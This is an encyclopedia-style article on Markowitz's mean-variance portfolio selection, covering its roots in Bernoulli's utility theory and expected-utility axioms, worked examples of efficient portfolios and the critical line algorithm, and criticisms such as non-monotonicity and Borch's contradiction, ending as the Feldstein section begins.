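# Markowitz mean-variance portfolio selection: an early model of risk aversion and its limits in strategic settings

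## Choice under risk before 1952

Mean-variance portfolio selection is a method for dividing money among investments whose returns are uncertain. Harry Markowitz, an economist trained at the University of Chicago, published it in 1952. An investor who follows it describes each possible portfolio by its expected return and the variance of that return, and accepts more variance only for a higher expected return. The method became one of the foundations of modern finance, and it is among the simplest formal models of risk aversion. It assumes a rather special situation in which a single investor faces probabilities that nobody's behaviour can alter. Much of the later debate concerns risk created by other people or by the investor's own future decisions.

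Mean-variance selection builds on two older ideas. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians had asked what an uncertain prospect is worth to the person who holds it. By the early twentieth century, a few economists had begun to measure risk by how widely results spread around their average.

### Averages and spread

In 1738, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a Latin paper, translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. In it, he imagined a merchant with 8,000 ducats' worth of goods overseas. The goods can come home only by sea, and one ship in ten sinks.

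The expected value of the cargo is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability: 0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 7,200 ducats. This is the average over a great many such voyages. On any single voyage, the ship either arrives, which is 800 ducats better than the average, or sinks, which is 7,200 worse.

The variance is the average of the squares of those gaps: 0.9 × 800² + 0.1 × 7,200² = 5,760,000. Squaring stops the gains and losses from cancelling, but the result is in squared ducats, which a merchant would find hard to interpret. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 2,400 ducats.

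Suppose the merchant now puts 4,000 ducats of goods on each of two ships. Each shipment has a variance of 1,440,000 and a standard deviation of 1,200, and the variance of the total depends on whether the ships tend to arrive or be lost together. Covariance measures this as the average product of the two holdings' deviations from their averages. It is positive when the holdings tend to do well together and negative when one tends to do well as the other does badly. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it between −1 and 1. The variance of the total is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance.

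| Two holdings of the merchant | Covariance | Correlation | Variance of the total | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ships with independent fates | 0 | 0 | 2,880,000 | 1,697 |
| Two ships that always arrive or sink together | 1,440,000 | 1 | 5,760,000 | 2,400 |
| One ship, and a policy paying 4,000 if it sinks | −1,440,000 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting a cargo between two ships reduces risk only to the extent that one can sink without the other. If both always sink or arrive together, the risk is the same as with one ship.

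### Bernoulli's utility of money

The cargo's expected value is 7,200 ducats whether it travels on one ship or two. Mathematicians of Bernoulli's time valued a gamble at its expected value, so they had no reason to recommend splitting the cargo. A problem from his cousin Nicolas prompted Bernoulli to disagree with them. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The first throw contributes ½ × 1 ducat to Paul's expected value, the second ¼ × 2, and the third ⅛ × 4. Every throw adds half a ducat, so the sum is infinite, yet Nicolas remarked that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats.

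Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility, or usefulness, of the money instead of the money itself. He argued that a pauper holding a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. This assumption, dy = b·dx/x, makes utility y a logarithmic function of wealth x. The function is concave, meaning that utility rises with wealth but at a decreasing rate.

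To value a gamble, one averages the utility of final wealth over the possible outcomes and then finds the sure sum with the same utility, now called the certainty equivalent. If the merchant also has 4,000 ducats at home, the single ship is worth 12,000^0.9 × 4,000^0.1 − 4,000, or 6,751 ducats. Two ships are worth 7,033. More ships raise the figure, but never above the expected value of 7,200.

Risk aversion usually means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. A person whose utility is concave in wealth is risk averse. In Bernoulli's example, a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 on an even bet. Falling to 50 would lower his utility more than rising to 150 would raise it, so the bet leaves him with the equivalent of √(50 × 150), just under 87 ducats. A player who starts with 200 and makes the same bet loses the equivalent of only a little over six. Because aversion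 to a given risk falls as wealth grows in Bernoulli's model, two people can both gain by trading one. His Petersburg merchant can insure a cargo of 10,000 rubles for 800, although the expected loss is only 500. The merchant should buy the policy if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 should sell it.

Under logarithmic utility, the coin game is worth two ducats to Paul if he owns nothing and about six if he owns a thousand. But the logarithm was a guess, and the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached the same principle by 1728 using a square root, which gave a value of about 2.9 ducats. Bernoulli allowed exceptions to the logarithm, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom. He also did not prove that a reasonable person has to average utilities rather than combine them in some other way.

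### The expected-utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied that argument in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and gave the full axiomatic treatment in the second edition (1947). They started from choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and derived utilities from those choices.

The theorem needs four conditions on a person's preferences, which Crawford (1990) states in modern form in *Equilibrium without Independence*. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity means that their preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly. Independence means that, for any lotteries A, B and C and any positive probability p, they like A at least as much as B if and only if they like "A with probability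 p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

The argument from these conditions to a utility is short. Take the best outcome and the worst, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees some probability u at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and holding a ticket that yields the best outcome with probability u and the worst otherwise. Call u the utility of the outcome. Independence then allows a swap: inside any lottery, one can replace each outcome by its equivalent ticket without making the lottery better or worse. After all the swaps only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best is

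p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where the p's are the lottery's probabilities. The person prefers whichever lottery makes this sum larger. The sum is expected utility, and it is linear in the probabilities: moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another changes it by the same amount wherever one starts. How risk-averse the person is depends entirely on how the u's rise with money.

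Most of the dispute has been about independence. The argument for it is that C would occur instead of A or B, never alongside them, so it should not affect how they compare. Crawford's opposing argument is that the other three conditions treat probabilities much as consumer theory treats quantities of goods, and a consumer may reasonably value a combination because it is a combination. Independence rules this out for lotteries. People also sometimes violate it. When the psychologists Coombs and Huang asked subjects to rank two lotteries and a third that randomised between them, 45% of the observations were inconsistent with linearity. This is evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but it does not settle whether they should follow it.

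### Games and mixed strategies

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numerical utilities for the study of games. A game, in their sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a simple example, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins a ducat from Column if the sides match and loses one to Column if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side.

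A player can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, a probability distribution from which the player draws an action. In 1950 John Nash defined what economists now call a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each player) in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The coin game's only equilibrium is for Row and Column both to choose heads with probability one half. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

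His proof uses the linearity of expected utility at one step. For each combination of strategies, the proof lists every player's best replies to the others' strategies. An equilibrium is a combination in which each strategy is a best reply to the rest. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if the best replies always exist, if they do not break off abruptly as the others' strategies shift, and if any mixture of two best replies is itself a best reply. The last condition follows from linearity, because the payoff from a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs from its parts, so a mixture of two strategies that both give the maximum payoff also gives the maximum.

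In the coin game, let q be the probability that Column shows heads. Row's best reply is tails when q is below one half and heads when q is above it. At one half, heads and tails are equally good for Row, so by linearity every mixture of them is too. On a graph of Row's best replies, these mixtures form the vertical segment that joins tails to heads, and Column's best replies cross Row's on that segment. Without it, the two graphs could fail to meet. Crawford showed that this can happen when players' preferences violate independence, since they may be unwilling to randomise.

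### Dispersion as risk

Expected-utility theory explains a risk-averse person's dislike of a gamble by the utilities of its outcomes, without measuring risk as a separate quantity. Meanwhile, economists interested in securities had approached risk statistically.

In 1906 the American economist Irving Fisher, in *The Nature of Capital and Income*, distinguished three values of an uncertain income. A ticket with one chance in twenty of paying $100 has a riskless value of $100, the worth of the prize if it were certain, and a "mathematical" value of $5, which is its expected value. Its commercial value is what a given person would pay for it, perhaps $4. Fisher called the ratio of commercial to mathematical value, here four fifths, the coefficient of caution, and thought it depended on temperament and wealth.

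In an appendix, Fisher analysed a stock that had paid dividends of 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 4, 5, 7, 5, 3, 4 and 5 per cent over twelve years. The mean is 4.9 and the standard deviation 0.95. Using a probability table, he found a chance of about 96% that a future dividend would fall within two points of the mean. He advised investors to calculate the mean and standard deviation of past earnings, and from these the chance that earnings would fail to cover the interest on a company's bonds. They should use judgement only after these calculations, to correct for ways in which the future might differ from the past. Stabile and Putnam (2002), in *Irving Fisher and statistical approaches to risk*, rightly describe this work as pioneering. But Fisher used the standard deviation to find probabilities and did not make the coefficient of caution depend on it.

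The British economist John Hicks came closer in 1935, when he suggested that an investor might represent the probabilities of a return by a mean value and "some measure of dispersion" (quoted in Sullivan 2011, *A.D. Roy*). Sullivan notes that Hicks neither settled on the variance nor developed the idea.

Constantinides and Malliaris, in their history of portfolio theory, credit Jacob Marschak's *Money and the Theory of Assets* (1938) with expressing an investor's preferences by indifference curves in mean-variance space, each joining the pairs of mean and variance that the investor likes equally. Fuller (2023), in *Mises, Marschak, and Markowitz*, quotes Colin Read's account that Marschak also used covariances to describe how variation in one asset may affect another. Marschak later supervised Markowitz's doctorate at Chicago, but Markowitz said afterwards that he had not known the 1938 paper.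 *Jacob Marschak and the Cowles approaches to the theory of money* reports this with some doubt, pointing out that Markowitz cited a different Marschak article in a 1950 discussion paper and may have forgotten what he had read.

The fullest anticipation of Markowitz's model came from insurance. In a 1940 paper, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti considered a company that holds many policies and can pass part of each to a reinsurer. Reinsurance reduces the company's risk but gives away some of its profit. Barone (2006), in *Bruno de Finetti, The Problem of Full-Risk Insurances*, the English translation of the paper's first chapter, states the aim as bringing risk within the desired limits at the least loss of profit.

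Suppose the company holds two uncorrelated policies, each with an expected profit of 10, and their variances are 400 and 1,600. Keeping a fraction of a policy multiplies its expected profit by that fraction and its variance by the fraction squared. Keeping half of each policy therefore gives an expected profit of 10 and a variance of 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 1,600 = 500. Keeping 80% of the safer policy and 20% of the riskier one gives the same expected profit with a variance of 320, the lowest possible for that profit. In general, the company should keep fractions of uncorrelated policies in proportion to each policy's expected profit divided by its variance, until it keeps the whole of one of them.

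De Finetti wrote in Italian, and financial economists overlooked the paper for decades. In 2006 Rubinstein reported in *Bruno de Finetti and Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* that de Finetti had anticipated much of Markowitz's theory by more than ten years. In *De Finetti Scoops Markowitz*, published in the same issue, Markowitz agreed that de Finetti had essentially proposed mean-variance analysis with correlated risks and had solved the uncorrelated case. De Finetti saw why the correlated case mattered but gave no method for calculating the solution, and one of his conjectures about it was wrong.

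### A utility or a penalty

In 1952 an economist could model caution by averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes, or by taking the expected value and subtracting a penalty for spread. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) treats these as competing frameworks. Marschak had worked in both. His mean-variance curves date from 1938, and his *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) showed that adding a fourth postulate to the economists' theory of assets makes the rational person a maximiser of expected utility.

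For modest bets, logarithmic utility and a variance penalty can agree closely. Bernoulli's player with 200 ducats, staking 50 on an even bet, loses the equivalent of 6.35 ducats under logarithmic utility. The variance of the bet is 2,500, so a penalty of half the variance divided by wealth is 6.25 ducats. With a wealth of 100 ducats and the same stake, the figures are 13.4 and 12.5. If the player stakes all 100, the penalty is 50 ducats, but under logarithmic utility the prospect is worth nothing because one of its outcomes is ruin.

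Variance also differs from expected utility in that it is not linear in the probabilities. If the chance that the merchant's single ship sinks rises from 10% to 50%, the variance of the cargo rises from 5,760,000 to 16,000,000. At 90%, the variance falls back to 5,760,000, because a ship that is nearly sure to sink leaves as little uncertainty as one that is nearly sure to arrive.

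## How the mean-variance rule selects a portfolio

Markowitz had studied expected utility at Chicago but based his own theory on variance. In *Harry M. Markowitz*, an autobiographical note from 1990, the year he won the Nobel Prize, he traced the theory to an afternoon in the library reading John Burr Williams's *The Theory of Investment Value* (1938). Williams held that a share is worth the present value of its future dividends, which is their sum after each is discounted for the years until it is paid. Nobody knows future dividends, so Markowitz took this to mean expected dividends. But an investor who cared only about expected value would put everything into a single share. Markowitz knew that investors did not do this and thought they should not.

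Markowitz's article appeared in *The Journal of Finance* in March 1952 and was unusual for its time. *Editors' Introduction* (Fabozzi, Jacobs and Levy, 2024) cites a count by the finance scholar Campbell Harvey, who found that five of the six articles in that issue had no equations, while Markowitz's had more than twenty. When Markowitz defended his thesis at Chicago, Milton Friedman objected that portfolio theory was not economics. Markowitz later conceded that this had been true at the time.

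### Expected return on its own

Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, began with the rule he wanted to reject, which is to maximise expected return. Suppose an investor can buy n securities, and security i has an expected return of μᵢ. The investor puts a fraction Xᵢ of their money into each. The fractions add up to one. None is negative, because Markowitz excluded short sales, in which an investor borrows a security and sells it in the hope of buying it back for less. The expected return of the portfolio is

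E = X₁μ₁ + X₂μ₂ + … + Xₙμₙ.

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest μ. The investor therefore maximizes it by putting everything into the security with the highest μ. If several securities tie for the highest, any mixture of them is only as good as holding one of them.

An investor can divide money between two uncorrelated assets. Asset A has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and asset B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who splits the money equally has an expected return of 10%, and one who buys only B has an expected return of 12%.

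Hicks had suggested that anticipated returns could include an allowance for risk, but maximizing them would still give the investor no reason to diversify. If the investor takes five points off B's return because B is risky, B is left with 7% and all the money moves to A. Each security still has a single number, and the portfolio's number is still an average of those. The result is the same if discount rates differ between securities or change over time.

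Markowitz concluded that the rule failed as a description of investors and as advice to them, because diversification is "both observed and sensible". Whether it is sensible was open to dispute. In 1939, John Maynard Keynes had written that seeking safety through small gambles in many companies was "a travesty of investment policy" (quoted in Varian 1993, *A Portfolio of Nobel Laureates*). Answering a critic like Keynes requires showing what diversification achieves.

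### Why holding many securities does not remove risk

The law of large numbers implies that the average of many independent results will probably be close to its expected value. Markowitz cited Williams for the idea that an investor could spread money over all the securities that share the highest expected return, and so be almost certain of receiving that return. If this worked, nobody would need to give up expected return for safety.

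Markowitz replied that security returns are "too intercorrelated" for the law to apply. Write σᵢⱼ for the covariance between the returns on securities i and j, so that σᵢᵢ is the variance of security i. The variance of the portfolio is the sum of XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ over all values of i and j. For two securities, that comes to

V = X₁²σ₁₁ + X₂²σ₂₂ + 2X₁X₂σ₁₂.

With n securities, the sum has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms. An investor who holds equal amounts of each gives every term a weight of 1/n², so

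V = (1/n) × (average variance) + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance).

As n grows, the first part shrinks to zero and the second approaches the average covariance. Markowitz (1976) called this limit the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited*. Suppose every security has a standard deviation of 20%. The table gives the portfolio's standard deviation when returns are uncorrelated and when every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

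| Securities held in equal amounts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 11.0% |

In the correlated case, the first ten securities provide most of the reduction in risk, and the next 990 lower it by little more than a percentage point. After that, risk depends mainly on which securities the investor holds. Markowitz gave the example of a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less diversified than one of the same size that also includes utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. He argued that mean-variance selection, unlike counting holdings, leads to "the 'right kind' of diversification for the 'right reason'".

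### Efficient portfolios

Markowitz called his alternative, which weighs expected return (E) against variance of return (V), the E-V rule. Economists now usually call it the mean-variance rule. A portfolio is efficient if no attainable portfolio has a higher E without a higher V, or a lower V without a lower E. The efficient frontier is the set of (E, V) pairs of all efficient portfolios.

Let b be the share of the money in asset B, with the rest in A. Written as decimals, the two formulas become

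E = 0.08 + 0.04b and V = 0.01(1 − b)² + 0.04b².

Adding a little B to a portfolio that holds only A lowers the variance, even though B is riskier. V changes with b at the rate 0.10b − 0.02, which is negative until b reaches 0.2, so the minimum-variance mix holds 20% in B.

To pick one portfolio, the investor needs a rate of exchange between E and V. A convenient score is E − (γ/2)V, where γ is the investor's risk-aversion coefficient. With γ = 4, an increase of 0.01 in the variance costs as much as a loss of two percentage points of expected return. The score stops rising when 0.04 = (γ/2)(0.10b − 0.02), which gives

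b = 0.2 + 0.8/γ.

For γ = 4, the best mix has 40% in B.

| Share in B | Expected return | Variance | Standard deviation | Score with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 0.0100 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 0.0080 | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 9.6% | 0.0100 | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 0.0160 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 0.0400 | 20.0% | 4.0% |

The mix with 40% in B has the same standard deviation as A and an expected return 1.6 points higher. A alone is therefore inefficient, and so is every mix with less than 20% in B. As γ rises, the best share in B falls towards 20% but never below it, so even an extremely cautious mean-variance investor would not hold only the safer asset. An investor whose γ is 1 or less puts everything into B.

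The reduction in variance depends on the correlation. If it were 0.5 instead of 0, adding B to A would no longer reduce the variance, so A alone would be the minimum-variance portfolio. An investor with γ = 4 would still put a third of the money into B, for an expected return of 9.3% and a standard deviation of 11.5%.

The value of γ comes from the investor. Varian counts among Markowitz's insights that the calculation identifies a set of efficient portfolios but cannot single out the best one. Markowitz imagined that an adviser would compute the attainable combinations of E and V, the investor would choose one, and the adviser would find the portfolio that gave it. The efficient set also does not depend on using variance as the measure of risk. An investor who dislikes standard deviation, or the ratio of standard deviation to expected return, still chooses from the same set.

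James Tobin extended the model in 1958 by adding a risk-free asset. Suppose it pays 4%, and investors can also borrow at that rate. Every mean-variance investor then holds A and B in the same proportions, two parts of A to one of B, and γ determines only how much money they put into this mix. An investor with γ = 12 puts half their money into the mix and the other half into the risk-free asset. An investor with γ = 4 borrows an amount equal to half their own money and invests the total in the mix.

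### Lines and ellipses

Markowitz made most of his 1952 argument with diagrams of portfolios of three securities. Suppose a third asset, C, has an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%, and is uncorrelated with the other two. On its own, C is worse than A, which offers twice the expected return at the same risk.

A portfolio of A, B and C can be plotted with the share in A on the horizontal axis and the share in B on the vertical axis, because C receives whatever is left. The attainable portfolios form a triangle whose corners are the portfolios held entirely in C (at the origin), A and B.

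Markowitz drew two families of curves over the triangle. An isomean line joins portfolios with the same expected return. In the example, each point of B adds twice as much to E as a point of A, so an investor can swap one point of B for two of A without changing E. The isomean lines are therefore parallel, with a slope of −½. An isovariance curve joins portfolios with the same variance, and these curves are nested ellipses around the portfolio with the lowest variance. Here that portfolio has four ninths in A, one ninth in B and four ninths in C, and its expected return and standard deviation both happen to be 6.7%.

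The safest portfolio with a given expected return lies where the isomean line for that return just touches an ellipse of constant variance. If the line crossed the ellipse there, part of the line would lie inside, where the variance is lower. Markowitz stated, without showing the algebra, that these points trace a straight line as the required return changes. He called it the critical line.

In the example, the critical line runs up and to the right from the minimum-variance portfolio, adding one percentage point to A and one to B for every two it takes from C. It reaches the edge of the triangle when C runs out, at two thirds in A and one third in B. Going further would require selling C short, so the efficient set turns here and follows the edge to the corner where all the money is in B. In the other direction from the minimum-variance portfolio, the critical line leads to portfolios with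 less expected return and more variance, which are not efficient.

The two-asset mixes of A and B lie on the edge between them. The investor with γ = 4 and 40% in B is on this edge, so adding C does not change their portfolio. Investors with γ above 6 buy C, and extremely cautious ones hold nearly as much of it as of A, because its returns are independent of those of A and B. According to Varian, perhaps Markowitz's central insight is that a security's risk to its holder depends on its covariance with the rest of the portfolio as well as on its own variance. If C always rose and fell exactly with A, no efficient portfolio would include it, because replacing it with A would give a higher return at the same risk.

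The centre of the ellipses can also lie outside the triangle. In the case Markowitz drew, the efficient set starts on an edge, joins the critical line where the line crosses that edge, and leaves it at another edge. He left other cases to the reader, such as when two securities tie for the highest expected return and the efficient portfolio with the highest E may be a diversified one. With more securities, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional solid, but the efficient set is still a chain of straight segments from the lowest variance to the highest expected return.

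### The critical line algorithm

Drawings help find the efficient set only up to about four securities. In 1952 Markowitz wrote that methods for computing the set existed, but he did not present them. He published his method in 1956 in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*, after moving to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where he learned optimisation techniques from George Dantzig, the inventor of the simplex method for linear problems. Markowitz credits these techniques in his account of the 1956 paper. *The Critical Line Algorithm and the Constrained LASSO* (Schmelzer and Hastie, 2026) describes the 1956 paper as the obscure solution to the problem posed in the celebrated 1952 paper.

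The algorithm uses a test for whether a security belongs in the portfolio. For an investor with a given γ, adding a little of security i changes the score at the rate

μᵢ − γ × (covariance of security i with the portfolio).

At the best portfolio, this rate is the same for all the securities the investor holds, and it is no higher for any they leave out. Otherwise, the investor could raise the score by moving money from one security to another.

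Of the three assets, an investor with γ near zero holds only B, because such an investor cares almost only about expected return. The rate for B is then 0.12 − 0.04γ, because B's covariance with the portfolio is its own variance, and the rate for A is 0.08. The two rates are equal at γ = 1, where A enters the portfolio. Between γ = 1 and γ = 6, the investor holds a share b = 0.2 + 0.8/γ in B and the rest in A, and the rate for both is 0.088 − 0.008γ. The rate for C stays at 0.04 because C is uncorrelated with A and B. The common rate for A and B falls to 0.04 at γ = 6, where C enters. The investor holds all three assets at every higher γ, and the portfolio approaches the minimum-variance one as γ increases without limit.

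Markowitz's algorithm does the same for any number of securities. Between changes, the shares are linear in 1/γ, and one system of linear equations gives them. Schmelzer and Hastie list four events that can cause the next change: a security in the portfolio reaches its upper or lower limit; a security at its limit becomes worth trading again; some other constraint, such as a cap on one industry, starts to bind; or such a constraint stops binding. The algorithm finds which event happens first, updates the list of securities and constraints, solves the new equations and continues to the next event.

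The portfolios at which these changes occur are called corner portfolios. They determine the whole efficient set, because every other efficient portfolio is a mixture of two neighbouring corners. The portfolio for γ = 4, for example, is nine tenths the corner where C enters and one tenth the corner that holds only B. On a graph of V against E, the portfolios between two neighbouring corners form an arc of a parabola. Adjacent arcs have the same slope where they meet and differ only in curvature, so, as Schmelzer and Hastie remark, a reader cannot see on a plotted frontier where the holdings change.

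Early users found that the computation took a lot of computer time. Varian reports problems that took 33 minutes with Markowitz's full model and 30 seconds with a simplification by William Sharpe, who assumed that a single market index accounts for the co-movement between securities. The time saved came mostly from the covariances, of which there are n(n − 1)/2 for n securities, or 4,950 for 100 securities.

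Computing the frontier now takes very little time. In *The Efficient Frontier from a LASSO Solver*, Schmelzer (2026) computed the entire frontier for 494 large American companies on a laptop in 0.14 seconds, using daily returns from July 2021 to May 2026. He used a program written for the LASSO, a regression method that he and Hastie had proved follows the same path. The frontier had 94 corners, and its minimum-variance portfolio held 53 of the 494 shares. Solving for each portfolio separately took about 0.12 seconds, so 100 points along the frontier took 12 seconds and still missed the corners. The number of corners depends on how alike the assets are. Schmelzer found only 12 with 99 portfolios of shares, which are already diversified and so move closely together.

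### What Markowitz took as given

Markowitz recommended the rule for "investment" rather than "speculative" behaviour. An investor who likes E and dislikes V never accepts a fair bet, meaning one with an expected gain of zero, because it adds variance without raising E. Some people do accept such bets, and Markowitz suggested that the third moment might be connected with this. The third moment is the average of the cubed deviations from the mean, and it is large and positive when a small chance of a big gain balances a large chance of a small loss. A ticket that costs one ducat and has one chance in a hundred of paying 100 is a fair bet, with a variance of 99 and a third moment of 9,702. Someone whose utility depends on the third moment as well as on E and V would accept some fair bets. Markowitz suggested that the E-V rule was perhaps reasonable for institutions that want return, dislike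 risk and avoid gambling.

He also took the investor's beliefs as given. In his account, the investor first forms beliefs about future returns and then chooses a portfolio based on them. The 1952 paper covers only the second stage. In a footnote, Markowitz assumed that investors act as if they had probabilities for all the relevant events, even if these are partly subjective and not perfectly consistent. He proposed calculating provisional means and covariances from statistics and adjusting them with experienced judgement, much as Fisher had advised in 1906. He said that he had read only "the first page of the first chapter" of the story of how to make these estimates. Errors in the estimates carry through to the portfolio, and Fabozzi and colleagues list this among the criticisms that the method still attracts.

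The model covers a single period, so the investor chooses once and has no later decisions to anticipate. Markowitz replaced the sequence of returns over the years with one overall return and assumed that the investor's beliefs stay fixed, which he described as a limitation he meant to remove later.

The model also has only one investor, who chooses the fractions Xᵢ, and chance determines everything else. Varian describes portfolio theory up to the early 1960s as a theory of how an individual might choose from a given set of assets that did not explain how the choices of many investors fit together.

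Finally, the returns do not depend on what the investor buys. Markowitz stated this assumption in the third footnote of the 1952 paper, as a condition of his proof that expected return alone never favours diversification. Suppose instead that the investor is large enough to push up the price of B, so that B's expected return falls steadily from 12% for a tiny purchase to 4% if all their money goes into it. The portfolio's expected return is then 0.08 + 0.04b − 0.08b², which is highest, at 8.5%, with a quarter of the money in B, so this investor would diversify even if they did not care about risk.

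## How variance penalises gains, and when that matters

The mean-variance rule can lead to a plainly worse choice even in the setting Markowitz assumed, where a single investor faces fixed probabilities. Variance squares each deviation from the mean, so a result five above the mean adds as much variance as an equally likely result five below.

### A ticket that cannot lose

Suppose an investor can have either 1 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 or 11 with equal chance. The ticket's expected value is 6, and both outcomes lie 5 away from it, so the variance is 25. With γ = 0.5, the ticket scores 6 − 0.25 × 25 = −0.25. The sure payment has no variance and scores 1, so the investor takes it, although the ticket never pays less and half the time pays 10 more. The investor would even prefer receiving nothing, which scores 0, to the ticket.

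An option is dominated if it never pays more than another option and sometimes pays less. A monotone criterion never ranks a dominated option above the option that dominates it. The mean-variance rule is not monotone, and *μσ Games* (Dulleck and Löffler, 2021) describes this defect as well known.

Half of the ticket's variance comes from the prize of 11. The other half comes from the outcome of 1, which is 5 below the mean only because the prize raises the mean to 6. In the next table, only the prize changes.

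| The ticket pays 1 or … | Expected value | Variance | Score with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 5 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 6 | 25 | −0.25 |
| 21 | 11 | 100 | −14.00 |

The score rises until the prize reaches 5, then falls. An investor who owned the ticket with a prize of 11 could raise the ticket's score from −0.25 to 2 by promising to burn 6 of the prize if it won.

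The general condition is easy to derive. With probability p the investor receives a gain G at no cost, and otherwise nothing changes. The expected gain is pG and its variance is p(1 − p)G², so accepting changes the score by

pG − (γ/2)p(1 − p)G² = pG × [1 − (γ/2)(1 − p)G].

A mean-variance investor with risk aversion γ refuses a free chance p of gaining G when (γ/2)(1 − p)G exceeds 1, because the variance penalty then outweighs the expected gain. With γ = 0.5, a free ticket with a 50% chance of paying 10 gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.25, so the investor refuses it. The same investor would accept the ticket if the probability were above 60%. But for any γ above zero and any probability below 100%, the investor will refuse the chance if the gain is large enough.

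For an option with many outcomes, slightly raising one outcome x, with probability p, changes the score at the rate p × [1 − γ(x − E)], where E is the mean. The increase therefore lowers the score if x is already more than 1/γ above the mean. In the ticket example, 1/γ is 2 and the prize of 11 is 5 above the mean, so a slightly larger prize would lower the ticket's score.

We can use this condition to estimate how much the defect matters for ordinary investments. The investor with γ = 4 who put 40% into asset B had an expected return of 9.6% and a standard deviation of 10%. That γ applies to returns written as decimals, so it is not comparable with the 0.5 here, which applies to amounts of money. For this investor 1/γ is 0.25, so extra return counts against the portfolio only in years when it earns more than 34.6%, which is two and a half standard deviations above the mean. If returns are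 normally distributed, such a year comes about once in 160.

A different γ would change the investor's choice between the ticket and the sure payment, but it would not remove the sure payment from the efficient set. The sure payment has lower E and lower V than the ticket, so if these are the only two options, both are efficient by Markowitz's definition. An adviser who discards every inefficient option will still present the sure payment to the client, even though the ticket dominates it.

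### Borch's contradiction

In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used tickets of this kind to attack the whole rule in *A Note on Uncertainty and Indifference Curves*. A risk-averse investor's indifference curves slope upwards, because the investor accepts a higher standard deviation only in return for a higher mean. Borch claimed that such curves cannot exist.

His construction uses two tickets that win with the same probability p and pay the same amount x if they lose. A ticket whose prize is g above x has a mean of x + pg and a standard deviation of g√(p(1 − p)). On a graph with the standard deviation on the horizontal axis and the mean on the vertical axis, raising the prize moves the ticket along a straight line that starts at x on the vertical axis and has a slope of √(p/(1 − p)). With the right p and x, this line passes through any two points where one is higher and further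 to the right, including any two points on an upward-sloping indifference curve. The tickets at those points differ only in their prizes, so nobody who prefers more money to less could be indifferent between them.

*Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* describes an investor who is indifferent between any option with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225 and any option with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. With γ = 0.05, for example, both score 4.375. A ticket that loses 5 or wins 25 with equal chance is an option of the first kind, and one that loses 5 or wins 45 with equal chance is an option of the second. If the same coin decides both, the second ticket is better because it loses the same amount and wins more.

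Borch repeated the proof in 1973 and 1974. He said he would keep teaching mean-variance analysis but would warn students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* argues that his conclusion is too strong. The proof shows that a person cannot be indifferent between all pairs of options with the given means and variances, but a reasonable person might still be indifferent between some of them.

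Levy and Sarnat replied to Borch in 1969 with a two-step procedure. The investor first removes every option that another option stochastically dominates, meaning that the other option has at least as high a chance of exceeding any given amount and a higher chance of exceeding some amounts. The investor then applies the mean-variance rule to the remaining options. In the ticket example, the first step removes the sure payment of 1. But if the sure payment is 1.01, the ticket no longer dominates it, so both options survive the first step and the investor with γ = 0.5 refuses the ticket again.

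### Feldstein's criticism

Martin Feldstein's *Mean-variance analysis in the theory of liquidity preference and portfolio selection* (1969) appeared in the same journal as Borch's note, and James Tobin replied to both there in a two-page comment. Feldstein assumed that the return on a risky asset is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. An investor in such an asset can never lose more than the whole investment, and the distribution has a long tail of large gains. He gave the investor Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Boyle and Conniffe (2005), in *When does 'All Eggs in One Risky Basket' Make Sense?*, divide his criticism into three parts.

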